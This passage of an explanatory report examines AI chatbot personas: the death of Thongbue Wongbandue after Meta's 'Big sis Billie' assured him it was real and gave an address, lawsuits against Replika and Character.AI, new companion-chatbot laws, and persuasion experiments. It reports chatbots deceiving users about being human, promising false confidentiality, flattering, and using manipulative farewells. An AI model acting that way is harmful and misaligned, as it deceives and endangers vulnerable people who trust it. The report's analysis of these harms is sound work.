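The best-documented case of harm involving a persona's claim to be real is the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with the family and the full transcript of the chats.

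Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

He used Facebook Messenger to keep in touch with friends in Thailand, and there he came across "Big sis Billie", a character made by Meta itself. It had a picture of a young woman and played the role of an older sister. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. The replies soon became flirtatious, although he never asked for romance. He told the chatbot about his stroke and his confusion. It then professed feelings beyond sisterly love, and he suggested that they meet first.

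The chatbot offered to visit him that weekend. When he proposed going to see it instead, it said its apartment was a 20-minute drive away and that it would leave the door unlocked. He asked several times whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

On 25 March his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He left with a suitcase at 8.45 pm, hurrying to catch a train, and fell near a university car park about half an hour later. He died on 28 March after three days on life support. The death certificate gives the cause as blunt force injuries of the neck.

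The chatbot's claim to be real affected one step in this sequence, Wongbandue's decision to travel. The order of the messages is good evidence of this, because he doubted that the chatbot was real, asked about it, and requested the address only after it assured him that it was. His daughter thinks he would probably have been deterred if it hadn't claimed to be real.

Other things also contributed to that decision. The chatbot had flirted with him from the start, and it invited him and gave him the address. His illness made him easier to deceive, and by the last day he was sticking to his plan against his whole family and the police, so an honest answer might not have changed his mind either. The fall had more ordinary causes. He was 76 and rushing in the dark, and he could have fallen on the way to meet a real friend.

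The chat opened with a statement that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type throughout the chat, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. A notice does little for a confused man if the character then assures him that it is real, as Billie did. The freight company's chatbot also contradicted its own notice by introducing itself as the dispatcher.

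Meta declined to comment on the death. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters still flirted, suggested meetings without prompting and claimed to be real people. The behaviour was therefore not a one-off malfunction, but the test can't show how many other users believed the characters were real.

A case like this can show that a harm is possible and how it came about. No laboratory experiment would have revealed that a chatbot might send a man with dementia symptoms to an invented address. But journalists hear about the person who died and not about the people who laughed at the invitation or never replied, so a case can't show how often such harm occurs. It also can't isolate the effect of any one cue, because Wongbandue encountered Billie's name, face, family role, romantic manner and false claim to be real all together.

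### Replika

Legal complaints describe many more users than a single news story can, but they present one side's allegations, not a regulator's findings. In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Luka, which makes Replika. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), they alleged that Luka's marketing and product design were deceptive and that its advertising targeted vulnerable people. Encode, another of the groups, accused Replika of promising a "girlfriend and therapist" and then exploiting users for their time, money and data.

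Italy's data protection authority did make findings against Luka and fined it €5 million, but for different reasons. The authority's May 2025 press release, *AI* (Garante privacy), states that in February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no system for checking users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. An appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine.

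None of those grounds concerns manipulation or the character's warmth. The fine is still relevant to self-disclosure, because Replika invites users to confide in it and, according to the regulator, the company hadn't established its right to process what they said.

### Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the chatbot caused his death. According to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), she also alleged that it misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist.

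The company and its co-defendants, including Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

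Garcia's case ended in a settlement, so no jury weighed the chatbot's messages against Setzer's other difficulties. JURIST notes that he had been struggling with his mental health. The settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused his death, because companies settle cases they would rather not argue in public as well as cases they expect to lose.

Counting such cases wouldn't establish a causal effect either. If one in 10,000 people in some age group dies by suicide each year, a service with a million users of that age would have about 100 suicides a year among those users even if it had no effect on them. If lonely or depressed people are more likely to sign up, the number would be higher, again without any effect from the service. Researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use the service. The transcripts in an individual case can still show, for example,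 whether a character encouraged a user who was talking about suicide.

The evidence is firmer on what the characters claim to be. In June 2025, more than 20 consumer and digital-rights groups sent the FTC a complaint about therapy-themed bots, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025). The groups accused Character.AI and Meta of hosting bots that claimed professional credentials and promised confidentiality, according to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*. Anyone can talk to a bot to check whether it makes such promises, but whether this amounts to practising medicine without a licence is a legal question.

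In a test by consumer groups, a Character.AI therapist character said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Attorneys general from 39 states later cited the test in a court filing.

Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 tested that promise. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs, which had bid more than $32 million, as the platform's buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) rejects reports that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says adults' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner so that they can keep using them, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The court still has to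 approve the deal, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

The transfer may be lawful, and many users will be glad to keep their characters. But the company stored whatever adults told the therapist character and can pass it to a successor. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that offered sympathy and assurances of confidentiality made people feel they were taking less of a risk. An AI-identity notice wouldn't correct that impression, because people can know that a therapist is software and still believe that what they tell it stays private.

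## What laws and company policies say about personas

Meta's chatbot Billie opened with a statement that AI wrote its messages, then assured a confused man that it was real. Legislators have responded to cases like this partly with rules about notices and partly with rules about what a character may claim. They have also begun to regulate simulated emotion, features offered to children, and manipulation in general. These are the main laws:

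| Law | Whom it protects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | Everyone | February 2025 |
| New York's first companion law | All users of companions | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | All users of companions, with extra duties for known minors | January 2026 |
| China's interim measures | All users, with extra duties for minors and older people | July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (notice) | Everyone | August 2026 |
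| New York S9051B | Users under 18 | January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Users under 18 | Mostly July 2027 |

### Which assistants the laws cover

Most of the American laws apply to companion chatbots, so they cover an ordinary assistant only if it counts as one. SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A general assistant such as ChatGPT is arguably capable of that, whatever its developer intended. The Future of Privacy Forum warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that companies may remain unsure whether the law covers general-purpose products.

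New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, covers companion chatbots but isn't limited to them. The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". News reports, including Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), described it as a law on companion chatbots.

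S9051B exempts systems offered solely for customer service, or for efficiency, research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can discuss almost anything, so the law covers them. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, adds that the duty falls on whoever provides the system to the user. A company that puts its own name on a licensed model can't leave compliance to the model's developer.

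In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with companion bot laws by 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most cover only bots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Every state except Hawaii exempts bots for business purposes or other narrow functions.

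In April 2026, five Chinese government bodies issued measures for services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

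Most of these laws might therefore not apply to Maya, the imaginary pharmacy assistant, if she discussed only the chain's products and services. The EU AI Act, however, has no exemption for customer service.

### Telling users that the speaker is an AI

All twelve state laws require an AI-identity notice, but some don't require it in every conversation. SB 243 requires a company to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that they were talking to a human. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and users must get the information no later than their first interaction.

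Both tests assume an alert user, but Thongbue Wongbandue had bouts of confusion after a stroke. Under a recital to the EU Act, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them too. The recital guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. It might help with a product for care homes, but it's less clear that it would help with a character anyone can find on Messenger.

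Article 18 of China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person, and makes no exception for cases where this is obvious, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat the notice in a pop-up window or something equally noticeable. The provider must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.

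SB 243 requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. New York's first companion law requires clear and regular notices for everyone, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

There is little evidence on whether repeating the notice helps. The field experiments on notices tested them in single sales or freight calls, so they can't show what a reminder does for someone who has talked to the same character for three hours. Repetition should at least keep the notice from scrolling off the screen, as Billie's did, but the character's next message can still contradict it.

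### Claims to be human or licensed

Washington State's law deals with that contradiction most directly. Tobey and colleagues single it out because it requires companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to *any* user. Several other states require this only for minors, so their laws would not have protected a 76-year-old man.

California's SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires "reasonable measures" to stop an AI companion from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". S9051B is broader, restricting any output that suggests the system is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions".

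The word "fictional" could make S9051B apply broadly, because there is no exception for role-play that the user has chosen and understands. Read literally, S9051B would stop a 17-year-old from rehearsing a scene with an AI playing Lady Macbeth, though a court or the state's attorney general might read it more narrowly.

Several of the state companion laws also forbid companies to let a chatbot pose as a mental health professional, and at least eight other state laws deal only with mental health bots. Colorado's law covers other licensed occupations too, including health care providers, dietitians and lawyers. S9051B goes further for minors, restricting any suggestion that the system has a "personal relationship, professional relationship, or an authority figure role" with the user.

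That wording would clearly cover "your pharmacy nurse" if the assistant were in scope, even if it never claimed a licence. It might also cover a homework assistant that called itself "your tutor". The experiments on names, voices and wording didn't vary a professional title by itself, so there is no good estimate of how much the title "nurse" increases compliance. Legislators can forbid false credentials without that estimate, because a false claim about training can mislead a customer whatever its average effect on compliance.

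### Simulated emotion and attachment

The new laws describe relationship-seeking behaviour in more detail than any other part of a persona. S9051B restricts outputs framed as "personal opinions or emotional appeals", even when the user asks for them, and unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

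Both laws address flattery, but with different thresholds. California limits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", while New York's text refers simply to "flattery or sycophancy". In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum that Brinsa repeats, a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement, or flattery under New York's law. It also implies a feeling, so it might count as a claim to human emotion.

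China places similar limits on services for adults. Article 8 bars providers from pandering to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 prohibits services whose purpose is to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

Article 8 seems to require actual damage to relationships. That would be hard to prove for warmth alone, because the trial by Kirk and colleagues did not find an effect on social health. The evidence of harm from excessive agreement is stronger. In the trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, users of the sycophantic model became less satisfied with their real social lives.

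Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. On its face, this covers every manipulative farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested, including the "one more thing" teaser. S9051B might not cover the teaser, because the teaser makes no emotional appeal. SB 1119 comes closer, since it targets attempts to discourage a child from taking breaks.

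New York and California also restrict chatbot memory. New York's S9051B prohibits a system from using personal information that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. California's SB 1119 requires "persistent conversational memory" to be off by default, but lets a chatbot use information necessary for the child's safety. New York's restriction has no such exception. In Brinsa's example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks about a chocolate bar the next day. The chatbot might violate S9051B if it used its knowledge of the allergy to warn the child.

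Memory made almost no difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The participants were adults who used the system for a month, so the result may not hold for children who use one for a year. Still, legislators have restricted memory, and the evidence for doing so is much weaker than the evidence for restricting flattery. A limit on memory might be easier to defend as a privacy measure, because it reduces what a company can do with the things a child confides.

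### Protection of minors

S9051B lists twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features". Seven concern the persona or the relationship: suggesting that the system is human or has feelings, implying a relationship or position of authority, offering opinions or emotional appeals, flattering the user, bringing up the user's emotions unprompted, using old personal disclosures, and deceiving minors about the system's mechanical nature. Four others cover promoting self-harm or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, engagement that overrides safety measures, and sexual material. The remaining category lets the attorney general add other design features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

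The rules will affect adults too, because those who haven't completed an age check will get the restricted version. An operator may offer these features to someone in New York only after using an approved method to determine that the person isn't a minor. A user's own statement that they are over 18 isn't enough. Operators must offer more than one way of checking, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

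California lets companies choose between determining each user's age and applying the protections for children to everyone. Those protections include turning off push notifications and setting default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Parents can change the defaults.

The two states also differ in how they treat a single mistake. S9051B applies to features that produce a restricted output "at any point" during an interaction, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. SB 1119 mostly requires reasonable measures, backed by risk assessments and independent audits. A company can show an auditor that it tested for flattery, but it can't guarantee that its assistant will never flatter a child. How strict S9051B is in practice will depend largely on whether New York's attorney general pursues isolated replies or persistent patterns.

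SB 1119 may create a temporary gap in protections for minors. It deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors, including the reminder every three hours, but its replacements don't begin until 1 July 2027. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January, as California laws usually do, neither law will require those reminders for six months, though the general notice requirement will remain.

China instead forbids entire roles for minors. Article 14 bars providers from offering them virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. A character playing an older sister would be unlawful for a 17-year-old even if it never flirted and always admitted to being an AI. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other services the measures cover.

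Fines under China's measures are small. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which applies only when a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would worry a large company more.

### Manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. A persuasive persona falls under this ban only if it uses such a technique with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

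The Act doesn't define "manipulative". "Purposefully" suggests intent, but the article also covers techniques that distort behavior without being meant to, and a recital states that the harm need not be intended. This matters for language models, which might learn to exploit a user's emotions without anyone instructing them to.

The "one more thing" teaser probably wouldn't meet the Act's test because the harm is too small. On present evidence, a warm manner probably wouldn't meet it either. Billie is a stronger candidate because it claimed to be real before Wongbandue's fatal trip. The Act wouldn't have governed a conversation in New Jersey, and even if it had, a European court would still have to decide whether the harm was reasonably likely.

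Another part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it does require distorted behaviour and significant harm. Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

China's rule against manipulation bars providers from inducing users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Latham & Watkins transla​tes the prohibited method as "emotional manipulation", while City-Yuwa's Japanese version refers to psychological manipulation, which could also cover false urgency or misleading choices. Both readings would cover an AI companion that uses affection to sell virtual gifts.

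Article 8 also forbids content that induces users to reveal private or personal information, or tricks them into revealing it. Few rules address self-disclosure so directly. The chatbots that Zhan and colleagues instructed to collect personal details would presumably violate Article 8 if they were offered as companions in China. These measures would not cover a customer-service bot that did the same, but China's general privacy law would.

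### What AI companies allow

Most businesses that create an assistant's persona build it on another company's model, and that company sets its own limits. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may give it a different name and personality and may choose not to disclose which company's model they use. But Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely.

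The word "sincerely" allows for fiction. A user who sets up a story with a human character can have Claude stay in role, because neither side takes the character's statements as factual. S9051B has no such distinction for minors. Under Anthropic's approach, the pharmacy could call its assistant Maya and have it write as "I", but Maya would have to admit to being an AI if a customer sincerely asked. The invented ten years on a hospital ward would also be hard to reconcile with the constitution's honesty standards.

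Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code may be happy to rely on Claude without ever learning to program, but someone who has asked to improve their own skills may not be. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also rules out flattery and trying to maximise engagement. Operators can't override the ban on manipulating users against their own interests.

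OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company intends its models to behave. A year earlier, OpenAI had added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither developers nor users could override this section, though they could change the defaults for tone and style.

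Company policies cover adults and ordinary business assistants, which many of the laws leave out, but they are much weaker than laws in other ways. The companies can rewrite them at any time, users generally can't sue over a breach, and a model may not behave as its developer intends. Companies that run an openly available model on their own computers can also give it any character they like, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama.

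### Female voices by default

Public criticism has changed the default voice of some AI assistants, largely without legislation. In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report named after a reply that Apple's Siri once gave to a sexual insult. Most leading voice assistants then had female voices by default. The report argued that this presented women as obliging helpers, available at the touch of a button, and that meek replies to abuse made the problem worse. It recommended ending the female default and having assistants identify themselves as non-human at the start of an interaction.

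Some companies were already changing their assistants' voice settings. By 2019 Google had labelled its assistant's voices by colour and begun assigning one to new users at random. In 2021 Apple stopped preselecting a female voice for English-speaking users and asked them to choose during setup. Amazon added a male-sounding option for Alexa the same year but kept the original voice as the default. The timing is consistent with UNESCO's report having influenced these changes, but doesn't establish how much.

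UNESCO argued mainly that assistants shape what people expect of women. Later evidence supports part of this argument. In a cooperation game run by Bazazi and colleagues, people expected partners labelled female to be more cooperative. This result doesn't show that using Siri creates the expectation, which players may well have held before the game.

None of the laws in the opening table restricts the gender of a voice. The field results on whether a female voice gives a company more influence differed between debt collection and sales.

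### What technology workers made of "humanlike"

Technology workers have to translate phrases such as "anthropomorphic features" into products. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes how 30 of these workers in America thought about humanlike AI. The four researchers, all at Google, held seven online focus groups in October and November 2023. Six were for particular occupations, such as engineers, product managers and policy analysts, and one was mixed. Participants voted on statements such as whether their work had clear guidelines on humanlikeness, then discussed their answers for about two hours.

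Participants had different ideas of what "humanlike" meant. An engineer working on data dashboards asked, "how can you even define what it is to be human?" Some thought of back-and-forth conversation, or of apologies and other social niceties. Others mentioned jokes or the ability to do sophisticated work. One content manager found ChatGPT more human because it made common comma errors, though its designers probably didn't choose these as a persona cue.

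Participants worried that fluent, natural answers made errors harder to notice, but the policy analysts were more concerned about fraud. One had left a previous job because AI-forged identity documents were arriving faster than the company could handle them. Forged documents have nothing to do with an assistant's character, but participants used the same word for both concerns.

The study can't show how common these views are in the industry. Only four of the 30 participants worked on training models, and another five worked for organisations with their own generative AI products. People also tend to voice acceptable opinions in focus groups. The discussions took place before any of the laws in the table applied, so companies may now have better guidance.

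The wording of a law affects how easily engineers can test a chatbot against it. They can test whether the chatbot claims to be human or asks about a user's feelings unprompted. It is much harder to test whether its replies are "human-like", the term in SB 243's definition, because fluent language alone might qualify.

### Regulated features and tested cues

The laws concentrate on different features from the ones that raised compliance most in experiments:

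| Feature | Main experimental result | Rules that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Human name | No effect on humanlikeness by itself | None by name |
| Filler words | Large rise in truck drivers' interest in a load | None by name |
| Gender of the voice | Depends on the task | None by name |
| No AI-identity notice | Far more loan sales; no detectable gain in interested drivers | EU, China, twelve US states |
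| Simulated emotion and personal interest | More attachment, slightly more reliance | New York and California for minors; China if it induces dependence |
| Flattery and agreement | More reliance on AI for personal advice | New York and California for minors; China for everyone if excessive |
| Memory | Almost no effect on attachment | New York and California for minors |
| Pressure when leaving | Longer conversations | China for everyone; California partly, for minors |

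Part of the mismatch between the laws and the experiments is reasonable. Legislators were responding to deaths and to children's use of AI companions, and a feature can deserve restriction because it deceives people or worsens a crisis, even if it doesn't make the average user more compliant. Most of the experiments recruited adults, so they provide little evidence about how a lonely 13-year-old responds to simulated affection. The restrictions for minors are based more on caution and individual cases than on experiments.

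The gap is harder to justify for ordinary business calls, where filler words and the lack of a notice had large effects. In Europe, Article 50 would now require chatbots like the freight platform's and the loan company's to disclose that they were AI. Many of the American companion laws would exempt them as business tools, and China's new measures would exclude them because they offered no continuing emotional interaction. Older telemarketing and consumer protection laws may still apply to such calls, but they weren't written to address artificial filler words.

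## Whether developers should restrict persuasive persona features

The law leaves gaps for many business assistants, and developers can decide what kinds of character to allow in those cases. The pharmacy chain could launch Maya as designed, keep her name but drop the invented nursing career, or go back to "Medicines help".

### The case for restriction

A soft voice and a portrait may win customers' trust without giving them any information about their medicines, whereas customers can at least check an argument.

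People may also be unable to correct for the cues. Freire and colleagues argue that fluent language may lead people to respond to a system as if it had a mind, even when they know it is a computer program. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. If so, explaining the cues to customers won't fully protect them, and the developer is better placed to act.

Companies have reasons not to restrict these features. The freight platform's chatbot attracted many more interested drivers when it said "um", and the platform kept the feature. It could have done so without anyone intending to manipulate drivers, because a company that compares versions by sales will keep the one that sells more and may never investigate why.

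A small effect can also change what many people do. Suppose 10% of people would follow a poor recommendation from a plain assistant, and a persona raises compliance by a d of 0.05, about half the largest increase in trust consistent with the trust-game data. About 10.9% would then follow the recommendation, which is nine million more people if a billion receive it.

This last argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes the effect exists and has the same direction for most people. There was almost no difference in the trust game. The same multiplication applies to good recommendations, so a persona that got nine million more people to take the right tablets would be a reason against restriction.

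### The case against restriction

The effects of personas vary, and sometimes a persona lowers trust or influence instead of raising it. A humanlike design lowered reported trust in Japan, and angry customers thought worse of a company when a humanlike chatbot failed them. In the flood-barrier experiment, the plain assistant weakened people's confidence in experts more than the warm one did. A rule against warmth could therefore make some assistants more influential.

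Many users also want humanlike systems. In the ten-country survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76.2% said they would prefer an AI more humanlike than the one they had just used. But they judged humanlikeness largely by the conversation, so many may have wanted a better conversation rather than an AI with a name and a life story.

Personas can have practical benefits too. A voice helps people who can't read a screen, and socially anxious people revealed more to a virtual human than to a real person on video. The evidence that personas help learning is weaker. Students in Jones and Zellou's study remembered as much whatever their tutor's accent or gender, though a patient character might keep a child practising fractions.

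Opponents can also argue that a ban on persuasive personas would miss the larger sources of AI's influence. Several large experiments bear on this.

### What makes AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Most participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it with one of 19 models that argued for a set position. The researchers varied the models' size, training, instructions and information about the user.

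Training mattered most, raising persuasiveness by up to 51%. In the most successful method, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies at every turn, a second model predicted how much each would change the person's mind, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 percentage points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model.

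The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, which was 27% more than the 8.3 points from just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling, in which the model shares personal experiences, is the strategy most like giving a persona a life story, and it was less persuasive than facts. Drawing out the user's views before arguing, which resembles the attentive manner of many personas, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

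The more persuasive versions generally made more factual claims, but those claims were often less accurate. With the facts instruction, 62% of the claims made by a 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

Some of the same researchers, working with the UK AI Security Institute, then tested AI against skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, covers 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The AI used the facts strategy, and most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. It changed people's opinions more than every group did:

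| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

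The AI's advantage extended to compliance. In another of the experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p, mainly by giving facts about what a donation achieves. About four and a half months later, however, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect in the opinion experiments also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

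An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no such advantage. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the average difference between AI and human persuaders was only 0.02 standard deviations. The search for studies ended in May 2025 and included models as old as GPT-3, so better models and better instructions may explain the newer result. Results also varied considerably between studies. Hölbling and colleagues report that the AI model, the conversation format and the topic together explained 82% of this variation, but they had only 12 estimates, and a statistical model with several factors can fit so few points well by chance.

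None of these three projects tested persona cues. Hackenburg and colleagues and the June 2026 researchers did not vary names, voices or stated roles, and Hölbling and colleagues did not compare such cues. In the closest thing to a test, which was accidental, limiting the AI's length and speed raised ratings of its humanlikeness by 7.5 points out of 100 but reduced its effect on opinions by 4.2 points. Seeming more human did not make up for saying less, although the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

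Together, the results show that an AI can be highly persuasive without an elaborate persona. They don't show that a persona would add nothing.

### Experiments that changed who seemed to be speaking

Two experiments varied persona cues while an AI argued with people about their beliefs, and their results conflict. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that the participant held. They told some of the 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", and separately gave the model a humanlike or a neutral style. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and neither cue made a significant difference.

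Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayesian analysis in which the data were about 518,000 times more probable if the cues had no effect than under a model with both cues and all their interactions. That figure exaggerates the evidence for no effect, because this kind of analysis penalises a model for every unnecessary term. A small effect of one cue is much harder to exclude. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, though the result was the same when the researchers excluded people who had noticed the AI.

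The second experiment found that a chatbot persuaded people much more when they were told it was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. The chatbot always had the same instructions, but the researchers told some people that it was an AI and others that it was a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better because they thought people would feel less threatened by a machine, but people saw the supposed human as more neutral.

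The study excluded 87 people who were told their chatbot partner was human but doubted it, which left about 180 in that group. People who resisted the argument might have been more likely to suspect a chatbot. If the 87 changed their minds only as much as people in the AI-label group, including them would reduce the gap from about 6 points to 4. The false label probably still made the chatbot more persuasive, but by less than reported.

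Ballot and colleagues think the difference from the earlier experiment could come from the more personal subject or from growing wariness of AI. The cue that increased persuasion was a false claim to be human. A friendly style made no detectable difference in the one experiment that tested it.

In everyday use, assistants try to persuade people even when no one has asked them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, without instructing them to persuade, and found at least one persuasive technique in all but three of 7,657 replies. The most common was logical appeal, in 69% of replies. This definition of persuasion is very broad, since it includes explaining why one option is better than another, and the audit didn't measure whether the replies would change anyone's mind. Still, the results suggest that removing Maya's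 name and portrait would leave most of her ways of influencing customers intact.

The claim that a ban would miss larger sources of influence therefore holds up well, at least for arguments about politics and beliefs. Restrictions could still be worthwhile. An assistant needs facts and reasons to be useful, so a developer can't remove them without ruining the product, but the pharmacy can drop the invented nursing career and customers would lose almost nothing.

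### Notices about the AI and its aims

The simplest option is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Early experiments on AI labels had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes some in which people judged labelled messages less persuasive and one in which the reduction was minimal.

People can be persuaded by a message they judge unpersuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, and support rose by almost 10 points out of 100. Labeling the argument as written by an expert AI changed this increase by only 0.1 points compared with giving no author (margin of error ±1.8 points). Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more when messages sound more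 human, which would matter for personas, but they tested only factual, impersonal messages.

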